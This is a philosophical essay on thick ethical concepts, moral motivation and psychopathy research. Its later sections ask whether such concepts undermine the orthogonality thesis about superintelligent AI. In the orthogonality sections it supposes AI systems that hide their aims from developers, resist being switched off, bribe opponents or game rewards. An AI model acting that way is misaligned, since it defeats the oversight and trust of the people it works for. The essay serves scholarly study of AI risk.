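Even if a network worked out from the marks alone what the villagers care about, it need not care about those things itself. People often understand values they don't share. The historian, for example, understands the officers' code of honour without feeling any pull towards duelling. It is less clear whether this is possible for every thick concept, because some philosophers think that fully understanding certain concepts gives a person a motive to act.

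### Williams's observer

Williams called someone in the historian's position an "insightful observer". The question of whether such an observer is possible goes back to Foot and Murdoch's seminar, where Williams first heard the idea that people might be unable to pick up an evaluative concept unless they shared its "evaluative interest". He called this idea Wittgensteinian. In *Williams's Debt to Wittgenstein*, Queloz and Krishnan also trace his interest in the point of thick concepts to Wittgenstein.

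Kirchin notes that sharing an evaluative interest could mean two things. The historian might have to agree with the officers that refusing a challenge is shameful, or she might need only a more general interest that the concept of honour serves, such as wanting the respect of people she respects. Kirchin thinks Williams meant the second, which leaves her free to find duelling stupid.

A. W. Moore drew a related distinction in "Maxims and Thick Ethical Concepts" (2006). Someone with a *disengaged* grasp of a concept can recognise when it applies and understand other people who use it. Someone with an *engaged* grasp can do this too, but also feels enough at home with the concept to use it in her own thinking and decisions. The historian has a disengaged grasp of the officers' concept of honour, and the officer who lies awake ashamed has an engaged one. Moore's distinction leaves open how much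 of the evaluative point a disengaged grasp requires, so McDowell and his opponents could both accept it.

Legal philosophers needed a similar distinction, because a lawyer can say what the law requires without thinking that anyone ought to obey it. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart imagined an observer who treats a red traffic light only as a sign that cars will probably stop. This observer misses that drivers take the light as a reason to stop. A better observer reports that the drivers accept a rule and describes how they regard it, without accepting it herself.

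Joseph Raz added that such an observer can make what he called detached statements. Suppose a meat-eater warns a vegetarian friend, "You shouldn't eat that, it has meat in it." He is speaking from the vegetarian point of view, and from that point of view he is right, though he doesn't himself think the meat is a reason to refuse the dish. He is also doing more than reporting what vegetarians believe, since his friend may not know that the dish contains meat. In the same way, the historian could correct a young officer who wrongly thought that a joke about his horse had touched his honour.

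### Rival outlooks

Someone who reads widely will come to understand many conflicting outlooks. Suppose a woman reads the rule of a convent, the record of a blasphemy trial and a memoir of the 1960s. She can see why the nuns praise a novice as chaste, why the judges call a pamphlet blasphemous, and why the memoirist, who has given up both religion and sexual restraint, calls herself liberated. But the reader can't endorse all three outlooks, because the memoirist celebrates what the nuns and the judges condemn. The reader must therefore understand at least one of these concepts without sharing its values.

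This argument from plurality is more convincing about endorsement than about motivation. A woman who left a convent at twenty might be both proud and ashamed of her new freedom, so the same person can be moved by outlooks that she couldn't consistently endorse. But a good historian may understand dozens of outlooks, including codes of duelling, caste and ritual purity, and it would be strange if she felt drawn to all of them.

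A critic might reply that she doesn't fully understand the concepts whose values she doesn't share. But this makes it hard to explain how people reject a concept intelligently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people regard a concept as objectionable when their own values rule out the values it embodies. An atheist who objects to "blasphemous" in this way needs to know what believers are condemning when they use it. If the atheist thought they objected only to loud voices in church, she would be rejecting a different concept.

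Gopal Sreenivasan and Kirchin both hold that understanding a community's evaluations doesn't require accepting them. Kirchin mentions an opposing position, which Sreenivasan attributes to Susan Hurley and Donald Davidson. On that position, an anthropologist who has understood the evaluations must sincerely accept them, so they can't have been very alien to the anthropologist.

Kirchin thinks Inseparabilists can accept all this, because they need only claim that the reader must appreciate a concept's evaluative point. He imagines a group with the concept "schmaboo", which resembles "taboo" but has some strange restrictions, such as that nothing is schmaboo after dark. An anthropologist who finds the restrictions senseless and the punishments horrifying can still make progress in understanding the concept by drawing on her own concepts of taboo, blame and limits, and by imagining or pretending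 that she is a member of the group. Kirchin doubts she could get far with only concepts like "chair" and "left" and a bare notion of being for or against something.

On this view, someone who understands "schmaboo" may be moved by it only in imagination. A reader who follows the nuns' outlook closely might briefly feel dismay at a novice's lapse, as she might when reading a novel, and feel none once she stops reading. This seems a good description of how people usually come to understand unfamiliar values, but it is harder to show that they could not do so in any other way.

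The argument from plurality also doesn't cover a reader who has no values at all. Our reader can understand the nuns partly because she admires self-control elsewhere, perhaps in athletes.

### When reflection destroys knowledge

A member of a community can also come to see its concepts from the outside, as Williams's observer does. Williams imagined a "hypertraditional" society, which is as homogeneous as possible and hardly reflects on its own practices. Its members use thick concepts but not thin ones such as good or right. Suppose they call it impious to eat before one's elders. They apply the word carefully and correct each other's mistakes, and Williams was willing to say that they *know* that eating first is impious.

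Suppose a young man meets travellers who eat whenever they are hungry, and he wonders whether his people's way of life is good. He needs the thin concept "good" to ask this, and Williams thought such concepts were products of reflection. If he decides that the elders' privileges are indefensible, he may no longer be able to think of anything as impious. If that happens, he no longer knows that eating first is impious, although he hasn't discovered that it isn't. Williams concluded that in ethics "reflection can destroy knowledge".

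One objection draws on Elstein and Hurka, who analyse thick concepts partly in terms of "good". If they are right, the young man must already have had some concept of goodness to understand "impious", so merely acquiring that concept can't be what unsettles him.

It is also unclear whether he loses the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he might stop using it because it no longer suits his outlook, or use it for a new purpose, such as calling someone "impious" as a compliment. If he can keep the concept after dropping the evaluation, the evaluation wasn't essential to it. But an Inseparabilist can reply that he keeps only a disengaged grasp of it. He remembers why eating first used to shock him, and he could still tell the travellers what would shock his grandmother.

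Moore reads Williams in roughly this way. Kirchin reports that Moore thinks people who have reflected can no longer make the old judgements themselves, but can grasp the concepts well enough "from without" to see that the judgements were knowledge. Moore also uses the young man's case to argue against Separability. If "impious" were a neutral description with a condemnation attached, reflection would remove only the condemnation. The young man would still know the neutral part, so it would be needlessly paradoxical to say that his knowledge was gone. Moore thinks the young man would in fact have no reason to keep grouping those acts together.

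This is a fair point against Hare's analysis. It is weaker against Elstein and Hurka's, which don't provide a neutral description that picks out the same acts. A Separabilist could also say that the young man stops using the grouping because he no longer cares about it, and that this doesn't show he couldn't use it.

Kirchin thinks Williams was too pessimistic about reflection. After comparing the two ways of life, the young man might conclude that his people treat the old much better than the travellers do, and return home with more confidence in the word "impious".

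### Seeing a situation as the virtuous person sees it

Suppose a newcomer stands alone at a party, too shy to join a conversation. One guest notices and goes over to talk to her. Another guest could describe the newcomer's shyness just as accurately, but he stays by the food. We would naturally say that both guests see the same thing but only one cares.

McDowell denied this in a 1978 paper and in "Virtue and Reason" (1979). He thought a kind person's view of such a situation is enough to explain why she acts, without a separate desire to be kind. Anyone who shared her view completely would also see a reason to go over, so the man by the food doesn't quite share it. If a kind person fails to act because she is tempted to stay where she is, McDowell would say the temptation has clouded her view.

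Murdoch also thought that much of morality consists in how we see people. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), she described a mother-in-law who finds her son's wife vulgar, undignified and juvenile, but always treats her perfectly. Suspecting that she has been snobbish and jealous, the mother-in-law looks again, and over time she comes to see the young woman as refreshingly simple, spontaneous and youthful. Her outward behaviour doesn't change, but Murdoch thought the mother-in-law had done real moral work.

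All the words in Murdoch's example are thick, and the mother-in-law's perception and feelings plausibly change together. But a novelist might arrive at the same new description just by trying to draw the character well, without feeling warmth towards anyone. McDowell could answer that the novelist still doesn't see the daughter-in-law quite as the mother-in-law does. But he could say this of anyone who isn't moved, so the answer needs some independent sign of what that person has failed to see. Depression makes the problem worse, since a depressed man may see exactly why the newcomer needs company and be unable to care.

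McDowell's claim is compatible with the existence of Williams's observer. The claim is about people who see for themselves what kindness requires of them, and an observer can report what a kind person would do without having seen this for themselves.

### Internalism, externalism and the amoralist

The general form of this dispute is about moral judgement. *Motivational internalism* is the view that sincerely judging that one ought to do something is necessarily connected with being motivated to do it. In the simplest version, anyone who makes the judgement has at least some motivation, even if other desires outweigh it. Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) defends a weaker version, which requires motivation only from people who are practically rational, and so allows for people who lack it because of depression or weakness of will. *Externalists* hold that the connection is contingent,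 and that most people act on their moral judgements because they also want to do what is right.

Externalists such as David Brink appeal to the *amoralist*, someone who judges that certain acts are wrong and doesn't care. If such a person is possible, at least the simple version of internalism is false. Internalists usually reply that the amoralist uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean something like "what other people call wrong". Smith compared the amoralist to a woman, blind from birth, who has a machine that lets her name the colours of things through her skin. She might be as reliable as anyone with sight, but people will still disagree about whether she has fully mastered colour concepts. Smith thought that the amoralist's reliability likewise doesn't settle whether the amoralist has fully mastered moral concepts.

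Internalism about "ought" doesn't automatically extend to thick concepts. If "cruel" entails "bad", as Elstein and Hurka think, an internalist about "bad" should expect anyone who sincerely calls an act cruel to have some motive against it. If the praise in "chaste" comes only from how people use the word, as Väyrynen thinks, someone might sincerely judge that Isolde is chaste without having any motive in favour of chastity. Williams's observer doesn't refute internalism about "ought" or about thick concepts, because she says only what other people would find dishonourable.

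### Evidence from psychopathy

The argument from plurality is little help with "cruel", because almost everyone who understands the word also dislikes cruelty. People with psychopathy may be an exception. Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes superficial charm, poor impulse control, and a lack of empathy and guilt. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose work shaped the modern diagnosis, compared it to colour-blindness. Sackris's *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* quotes a passage in which Cleckley wrote that goodness and evil had "no power to move" one of his patients. But Cleckley also thought the patient couldn't see that other people were moved, which would be a failure of understanding as well.

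Early experiments seemed to support Cleckley. Children as young as three distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. They say talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says. In 1995 the psychologist R. J. R. Blair reported that a small group of prisoners with psychopathy didn't make this distinction reliably. Oddly, they tended to treat conventional rules as moral ones. Blair suggested they were trying to look reformed in the hope of an early release.

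Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove this incentive. They gave 109 imprisoned offenders a list of misdeeds and told them that exactly half would be wrong even if no rule forbade them. The offenders' total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they sorted the list, though IQ and scores on some components of psychopathy did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that people with psychopathy can't know what is morally wrong.

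Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, objects that the new instructions changed the task. Blair asked the prisoners for their own opinions, whereas these instructions in effect asked them to guess what most people think. An anthropologist could do this well in a culture whose morality she rejected. Levy also notes that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in scores, as we might expect if offenders were working out a pattern in how others use moral words. Offenders who scored higher on the emotional component of psychopathy did worse on the task.

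The best-known study of "knowing without caring" is *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010). It compared 14 male offenders with psychopathy, 23 other male offenders and 35 men with no convictions. The men read 21 dilemmas, most of which involved harming one person to save several. Seven involved impersonal harm, such as diverting a runaway trolley with a switch, and 14 involved personal harm, such as pushing a man off a bridge. All three groups accepted impersonal harm more often than personal harm, and the groups did not differ significantly.

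This is weaker support than the title suggests. With only 14 men in the main group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. On four of the dilemmas, the men with psychopathy accepted the harm 20 to 40 percentage points more often than the others. Also, the question was "Would you do it?" rather than "Is it permissible?" If these men knew right from wrong but didn't care, we might expect their answers to show that indifference. But they may have given the answers they thought a decent person would give.

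In one dilemma from *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013), poisonous fumes threaten 53 hospital patients, and the only way to save them is to divert the fumes into a room where one patient is sleeping. The researchers asked 102 French students whether diverting the fumes would be acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would sacrifice the one person, but no more likely to call it acceptable.

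We would expect this result if the students judged alike and differed only in what moved them. However, the effect on choice was barely significant (p = 0.048), the researchers analysed the two questions separately, and none of the students had a diagnosis of psychopathy. Tassy and colleagues believed that Cima and colleagues had asked for moral judgements, so they thought their distinction could explain why the earlier study had found no difference. But Cima and colleagues report that they asked "Would you X?", so the two results still conflict.

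Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants in total. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual decisions in dilemmas and at 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning. Each correlation accounts for less than 3% of the variation between people. Marshall and colleagues found at best modest support for the common belief that people with psychopathy fail to understand moral principles. Even the larger correlation may not reflect a failure of understanding, because an "unusual" decision in these studies meant sacrificing one person to save more, which many philosophers defend.

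Other studies have found more specific differences. *Unfair offers, unfair offenders?* describes a result from Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012), in which offenders with psychopathy judged accidental harms more permissible than other offenders did. The suggested explanation is that they had little emotional response to the victim's suffering, so they gave more weight to the lack of intent to harm. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports an online experiment that asked some Americans whether they personally found an action acceptable and others whether society would. Its results suggest that people with more psychopathic traits differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

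There is good evidence that people with psychopathy can track many moral distinctions. They are unlikely to be blind to morality in the way Cleckley described. But internalists can accept this and still deny that these people know right from wrong without caring about it. Jesse Prinz holds that psychopaths either lack moral concepts or have very different ones from ours, and Victor Kumar says that they make only "proto moral judgments". Because a criminal record doesn't show that someone had no motive to avoid harming people, an internalist can also say that psychopaths have some such motive but that poor impulse control often overrides it.

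Levy's doubt doesn't depend on internalism. He thinks a person can't know that something is wrong without believing it. He predicts that some people with psychopathy would deny that certain moral rules bind them if they had no reason to impress anyone. Researchers could test this prediction without first settling what moral judgement is. If Levy is right, these people are like Williams's observer, except that the values they don't share are those of their own community.

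These studies also mostly test whether people judge an act wrong or acceptable, which are thin concepts. To test "cruel", researchers would ask people with psychopathy to tell friendly teasing from humiliation, or a strict punishment from a cruel one, and to say what the victims would mind. Someone who did this perfectly but felt nothing for the victims would still not be McDowell's extreme outsider, because he would know from his own life what it is like to be hurt, frightened or laughed at, and would probably have minded it.

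## Do thick concepts count against the orthogonality thesis?

Someone who understood cruelty perfectly but felt nothing for its victims would have the knowledge without the motive that usually goes with it. According to the orthogonality thesis, an AI system could be like this at any level of intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent can use these skills to pursue any goal, so Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which almost every point represents a possible agent. One such agent is far more intelligent than any human, and its only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips.

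Bostrom says "more or less" any goal because he allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In the discussion of *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, a reader argues that the thesis is dead because some goals don't fit into a simple model of the world. But Bostrom already allows this exception, and it only rules out complex goals for simple systems. Thick concepts raise a doubt about whether a very intelligent system could have a goal with nothing human in it.

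### Possible agents and likely ones

Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. On the weak form, for any goal that a mind could work out how to achieve, some possible agent pursues it with great intelligence. This excludes the goal of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, which no agent could achieve, but includes the goal of making paperclips.

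To explain the strong form, Yudkowsky supposes that aliens offer us a fortune for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make lots of them, and we would still remember to grow food and eat it. According to the strong form, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them as we would be. The strong form would be false if such an agent had to be a little stupid to avoid noticing that paperclips are pointless.

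Neither form predicts which goals AI systems will have. That depends on how developers build and train them, and Bostrom notes that a possible combination of intelligence and goal may be very hard to produce. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a 2022 post by Sasha Cooper, argues that people defend the modest claim about possible agents and then write as if intelligence and motivation were almost unrelated in real systems. An objection to orthogonality might therefore concern the weak form, the strong form or only the likely goals of trained systems.

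### An argument from thick concepts

An argument against the weak form might run as follows:

1. A superintelligence has an excellent model of the world, including human life.
2. An excellent model of human life has to use thick concepts such as "cruel" and "loyal".
3. Using a thick concept well requires grasping its evaluative point.
4. Grasping a concept's evaluative point requires being moved by it.
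5. Therefore, a superintelligence is moved by some human values.

If this argument is sound, no superintelligence could care *only* about paperclips. None of the philosophers discussed so far defends all of it. McDowell's argument about the outsider supports step 3, and his account of the kind guest at the party suggests step 4, although he didn't require the outsider to share the insiders' attitude.

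The argument resembles one that John Danaher sets out in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. On this argument, a more intelligent agent has more accurate beliefs, including moral ones, and if accurate moral beliefs motivate whoever has them, great intelligence rules out some final goals. Bostrom replies that if Hume was right that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire, the objection fails. If Hume was wrong, an agent might still have other desires strong enough to override the motivating beliefs, or it might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Bostrom adds that a system might be so alien that it had nothing like beliefs or desires, though Danaher thinks this merely restates the orthogonality thesis.

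In a later post, *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), Danaher finds it hard to defeat the suggestion that the system might never acquire the relevant moral beliefs, since a paperclip maximiser might have no need to find out what is really right. This reply is weaker against the argument from thick concepts, because a system trying to get wire past a factory guard has a practical reason to work out what the guard considers disloyal or cowardly. The argument also doesn't assume that objective moral truths exist, since people use thick concepts whether or not there are such truths.

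### Does a superintelligence need thick concepts?

A superintelligence that arose on another planet and never met us might know nothing about human life. So the argument can show at most that a superintelligence that understands *us* is moved by our values. This would still matter, because a system that wanted to hide its aims from its developers would have to understand them well enough to predict what they would notice and whom they would trust.

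Predicting people might not require thick concepts either. Suppose the guard sees a friend stealing wire, and the system wants to know whether he will report it. We would think about his loyalty and perhaps his gratitude for an old favour, but a system with unlimited computing power could simulate every particle in his brain and see what he says to his manager. Yudkowsky points out that we can write down formulas for agents that are larger than their environments and would pursue any goal we chose. Step 2 is false for such agents, which is enough to defend the weak form.

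A real system can't simulate every particle, so it needs a way of summarising people that takes less computation. Thick concepts are good summaries because people act on them. But the system only has to predict whether the guard will think reporting the theft is disloyal, not judge for itself whether it is. If it made this prediction by running a small simulation of the guard, the simulated guard might feel torn between his friend and his employer, but it wouldn't follow that loyalty influenced how the system used the prediction.

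Step 2 is therefore most plausible as a claim about systems with limited computing power and their need to predict how *other people* use thick concepts. The case for step 3 is also incomplete, because nobody has yet fairly tested McDowell's outsider.

### The genie who doesn't care

The standard reply to arguments of this kind denies step 4. Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, gave this reply in 2013 to Richard Loosemore, who had argued that a system would be too confused about the world to be dangerous if it took "maximise human pleasure" to mean putting everyone on a dopamine drip. Bensinger compared the system to a genie who ruins a wish without being stupid or malicious. The genie might understand exactly what the wisher meant and not care, because he wants something else.

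Bensinger doesn't need to reject the earlier steps. He suggests that a system might find it efficient to predict what we say by attributing beliefs and intentions to us, as we do with one another. He also explains why developers can't solve the problem by telling the system to do what they mean. An early version might not understand the instruction, and a later version that did understand it would already have other goals. This point is less convincing for language models, which learn a lot about what people mean before developers train them to follow instructions. But that affects only which goals are likely, and doesn't show that a system that understands what we mean must care about it.

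Describing an indifferent genie doesn't prove that one is possible. *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers a comparison with humour. An alien could learn to calculate which jokes people find funny without being delighted by any of them. Similarly, a children's entertainer can tell a joke that stopped amusing him decades ago. An Inseparabilist might object that he can judge the joke only because it once made him laugh. Even if that is true, he still knows when the children will laugh, though the joke no longer amuses him. A reader can also understand the nuns, the judges and the memoirist without endorsing them all, which is another reason to doubt step 4.

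People may find step 4 more plausible than they should. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports that people tend to infer moral motivation, as well as moral competence, from a machine's intelligence.

One could defend step 4 by definition, insisting that a system that isn't moved by cruelty hasn't really grasped what is bad about it. But then step 3 needs new support. To predict how people will use the word "cruel", a system plausibly must grasp the word's evaluative point in some sense, but it is much less plausible that this sense must include being moved, unless lacking that motive would make the system's predictions worse. The argument seems strong partly because "grasp" can mean one thing in step 3 and another in step 4.

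Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), makes a similar point about moral judgement. Suppose that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that motivational internalism is true. Then it seems the superintelligence would have some motive to act morally. Many philosophers accept at least some of these premises. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% favoured internalism, and 45% favoured externalism.

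Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a superintelligence announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, a strict internalist will say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. Dung observes that this "is not comforting." We could likewise deny that the system has the concept of cruelty, but the system would be no less dangerous.

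### Could a weak motive simply be outweighed?

Even if all five steps are right, and every superintelligence that understands people is moved by some of their values, Bostrom could still reply that another desire might override these motives. Danaher doubts this, because he thinks moral beliefs would give an agent *decisive* reasons. That may be true of the belief that an act is wrong, all things considered, but thick concepts usually provide only some reason for or against an act.

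For example, suppose a system tries to maximise

U = p − 10k,

where p is the number of paperclips and k is the number of cruel acts it commits. This system is moved by cruelty. It will refuse to torture someone for nine paperclips, but it will do so for eleven. Strictly speaking, step 5 would still rule out an agent that cared about nothing except paperclips. For the people it met, the difference might be hard to notice.

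A weak motive could matter more if acting on it took few resources. A superintelligence with a whole galaxy to use might spare the Earth even if it cared about us very little. *Orthogonality* opens with a dialogue in which two birds discuss nests with the "correct" number of stones. One bird hopes that aliens would use a tiny part of their resources to make correct nests. The other replies that correct nests wouldn't be even a low priority for the aliens. Someone who accepts step 5 can't say the same about human values.

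However, the outcome would depend on which values moved the system. Killing everyone painlessly in their sleep need not be cruel, so an aversion to cruelty might not prevent it. And if mastering a thick concept always meant adopting its values, a system that had read everything humans have written would also be moved by codes of duelling and caste.

### Pointless goals and reflection

Some philosophers think rationality requires more than skill at finding means to ends. Derek Parfit imagined a man with "Future-Tuesday-Indifference", who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday, though when Tuesday came he would mind the agony as much as anyone else. Parfit thought this pattern of concern irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be intelligent, since he might be excellent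 at prediction and planning.

Danaher calls this "a dubious definitional game". He suspects that Parfit's example persuades us because anyone really good at planning would be unable to keep up such an attitude. This is a reasonable suspicion about Parfit's man, who knows that he will soon regret his choices. But a paperclip maximiser would want the same thing every day, so its goal doesn't have this fault. The objection may add a few items to Bostrom's list of exceptions, but it doesn't threaten the weak form of the thesis. Danaher concluded in 2014 that, given the stakes, we should probably proceed "as if" the thesis is true.

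Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. But they argue that this ability would not be enough to put a system beyond human control, and that the system would need *general* intelligence, which includes stepping back from a task and asking what matters. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. Humans can also step back from their final goals, so Müller and Cannon see no reason why a general superintelligence could not.

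Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary program whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. People who worry about AI expect such a program to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Yet they don't expect it to realise that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery. Müller and Cannon think this distinction is arbitrary.

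In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Olle Häggström (2021) replies that the program could *consider* all these thoughts but might not *accept* them. One of them is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. Häggström says the program would reject this as false, because to it "negative utility" would mean winning fewer games. This reply doesn't work for "honourable", because what people mean by the word doesn't depend on the program's goal. The program would also need to know that people look down on bribery to guess whether its opponent would take the money.

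Another of Häggström's replies works better here. He supposes that "negative utility" means more violations of the Ten Commandments. The program could then classify killing everyone as having negative utility and still do it, since its goals concern only Go. It could likewise classify an act as dishonourable and still do it.

Häggström also explains why reflection might leave a final goal unchanged. An agent needs some standard to decide whether one goal is better than another, and a paperclip maximiser's only standard is the number of paperclips. It will normally find that keeping its goal leads to more of them. There are strange exceptions, such as a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser would then change its goal because doing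 so would lead to more paperclips.

Häggström admits that this reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal of this kind. The reasoning would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and anyone who knew them would have to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* puts the odds of moral realism at about 85%, but realism is only one of the three conditions, so the combination must be less likely than that, and probably much less likely.

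If Müller and Cannon are right, the weak form is false for general intelligence. But they recognise that a system might have moral insight without moral motivation, and ask whether this is really possible. Their objection therefore has the same difficulty as step 4.

### Do some abilities require particular goals?

Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. If so, removing a system's moral sensitivity might damage its general intelligence. Dung notes that Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral, so the weak form of the thesis could still be true. Railton's suggestion is more directly relevant to which systems are likely to appear.

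Dung's main reply is that being good at moral reasoning is an ability, while the thesis is about goals. A system might write the best ethics papers and still have making paperclips as its only final goal. He argues that undermining the thesis would require showing that a system must have certain final goals in order to have or learn certain abilities. He sees some evidence against such a requirement in reinforcement learning, where developers train systems by rewarding their behaviour. Systems can become excellent at maximising very different rewards, including badly chosen ones. For example, one game-playing system learned to collect points by moving endlessly in circles. Dung leaves open whether developers could train the very broad abilities of a superintelligence with just any reward.

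Thick concepts might be a case where the precondition holds, since a learner who had never minded anything might be unable to see why a night in a dark cellar is worse than an early bedtime. This is a better argument than one that relies on step 4, because it concerns how someone *acquires* the concept and doesn't require everyone who has it to care. But it would still be compatible with the weak form. People sometimes become callous after years in a brutal job without forgetting what cruelty is. A system might likewise need some concern for people to learn "cruel" and then lose that concern in later training.

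The argument could count more heavily against the strong form. If the only practical way to make a skilled predictor of people were to give it human concerns and then remove them, an indifferent predictor would be harder to make than its goal alone would suggest. A defender could reply that this is a fact about our training methods, and that someone who understood intelligence thoroughly could write the finished system directly. If the strong form is read this way, evidence about how systems learn hardly counts against it.

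### Selection pressure

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), an essay by the blogger lumpenspace, accepts that a genius paperclip maximiser is possible and that a genie can know what we meant without caring. It disputes that such a goal would last in a system that kept improving itself and competed with others. A paperclip maximiser would have to keep translating between its physics and the human idea of a bent piece of wire, and to resist any change that made its motives more useful. Rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake would not have to do either. Lumpenspace, who draws on the philosopher Nick Land, therefore expects the winners to pursue ever greater intelligence.

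Critics replied that this doesn't contradict either form of the thesis. Even the strong form concerns what a designer with a deep understanding of intelligence could build, and everyone agrees that competition favours some goals over others. One reader added that ants have been extremely successful without being clever. Lumpenspace answered that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

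It is also unclear how large the burden would be. A paperclip maximiser can do science and gather resources as long as doing so helps, and may have little need to think about paperclips until it has won. Lumpenspace concedes that a system with a stupid goal might defeat all its rivals early, but argues that it would still need great intelligence to stay in control. It would, but it could use intelligence to stay in control without wanting intelligence for its own sake.

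The essay is therefore best read as a prediction about which goals will survive. Lumpenspace lists results that would count against it, such as self-modifying systems that protect arbitrary goals from drift. Even if the prediction is right, it doesn't show that human values will survive, since a system devoted to its own intelligence might have no use for kindness.

### When greater intelligence changes the concepts

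The problem of translating a goal into new concepts arises even without competition. In 2024, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor made it part of a broader argument against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. If the strong form is true, goals can stay the same while intelligence grows. On the opposite view, which Taylor calls the Diagonality Thesis, final goals tend to converge on a single point as intelligence grows. Taylor's own Obliqueness Thesis is that both are false. Taylor argues that an agent doesn't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that are unaffected by it, so becoming more intelligent tends to change an agent's values without making all agents agree.

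One of Taylor's arguments for this concerns an agent's ontology, meaning its basic picture of what exists. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Agents tend to adopt more realistic ontologies as they become more intelligent.
2. An agent's goals are most naturally stated in terms of its ontology.
3. When the ontology changes, there may be no satisfactory way to restate the old goals in the new terms.
4. Therefore, an agent's goals tend to change as its intelligence grows.

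The third step is the most doubtful. Ideally, a new picture would keep the whole structure of the old one and add detail, as when we learn that water is H2O. Someone who wanted a glass of water before learning any chemistry can want the same thing afterwards. But Taylor thinks changes in physics have rarely worked this way, and finds the solutions proposed so far unsatisfactory. Taylor would withdraw the argument if somebody found a good solution.

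Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent agent would protect its goals. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he doesn't want more people to die. The argument works well when Gandhi knows what counts as killing someone. But suppose engineers can copy people into computers, and he has to decide whether deleting one of two identical copies is murder. He still opposes murder, but that may not settle whether the concept covers this case. He could guard his goal carefully and still end up with one that his younger self wouldn't have recognised.

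A defender of the strong form could say that this difficulty comes from the goal and doesn't make the agent any harder to build. If aliens paid us for paperclips, we would also have to find out whether a microscopic paperclip counted, but we could ask them. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has nobody to ask, and has to settle the question with whatever habits of thought it already has. A more intelligent version of the same agent might settle it differently.

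Thick concepts make Taylor's argument more persuasive. Suppose the young man in Williams's hypertraditional society has devoted his life to preventing impiety. After he meets the travellers, he can no longer think of anything as impious, so his goal loses its point. This happens because he understands more about people, not because of a discovery in physics. If Inseparability is true, any agent that states its goals in thick terms risks something similar whenever it improves its understanding of people. A Separabilist can also accept the example, and say that new information changed what the young man thought was bad.

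The most serious threat that thick concepts pose to orthogonality is that learning about the world may force an agent to revise its goals, but this affects only agents whose goals depend on thick concepts. An agent that wants to reduce cruelty may have to revise its goal as it learns more about minds. A paperclip maximiser that uses "cruel" only to predict people's behaviour can revise the concept without changing its goal.

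## Can beliefs and values be separated in a formal model of an agent?

Taylor's Obliqueness Thesis denies that an agent divides neatly into beliefs and values. Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, seems to divide them from the start. It describes an agent with two functions. The probability function P gives each possible state of the world a number from 0 to 1, which measures how strongly the agent believes in it. The utility function U measures how much the agent wants each outcome. The agent then chooses the act *a* with the highest expected utility,

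EU(a) = Σ P(w) U(a, w),

where the sum covers every state *w*.

Suppose a gardener is deciding whether to cover her tomatoes tonight. She thinks the probability of frost is ½. For her, covering them has a utility of 8 if there is a frost and 2 if there isn't, while leaving them uncovered has a utility of 0 if there is a frost and 6 if there isn't. The expected utility of covering them is ½ × 8 + ½ × 2 = 5, and that of leaving them uncovered is 3, so she covers them. A better weather forecast would change her probabilities without affecting her utilities, and coming to dislike tomatoes would do the reverse. If every agent worked like this, it would be easy to separate its world model from its values.

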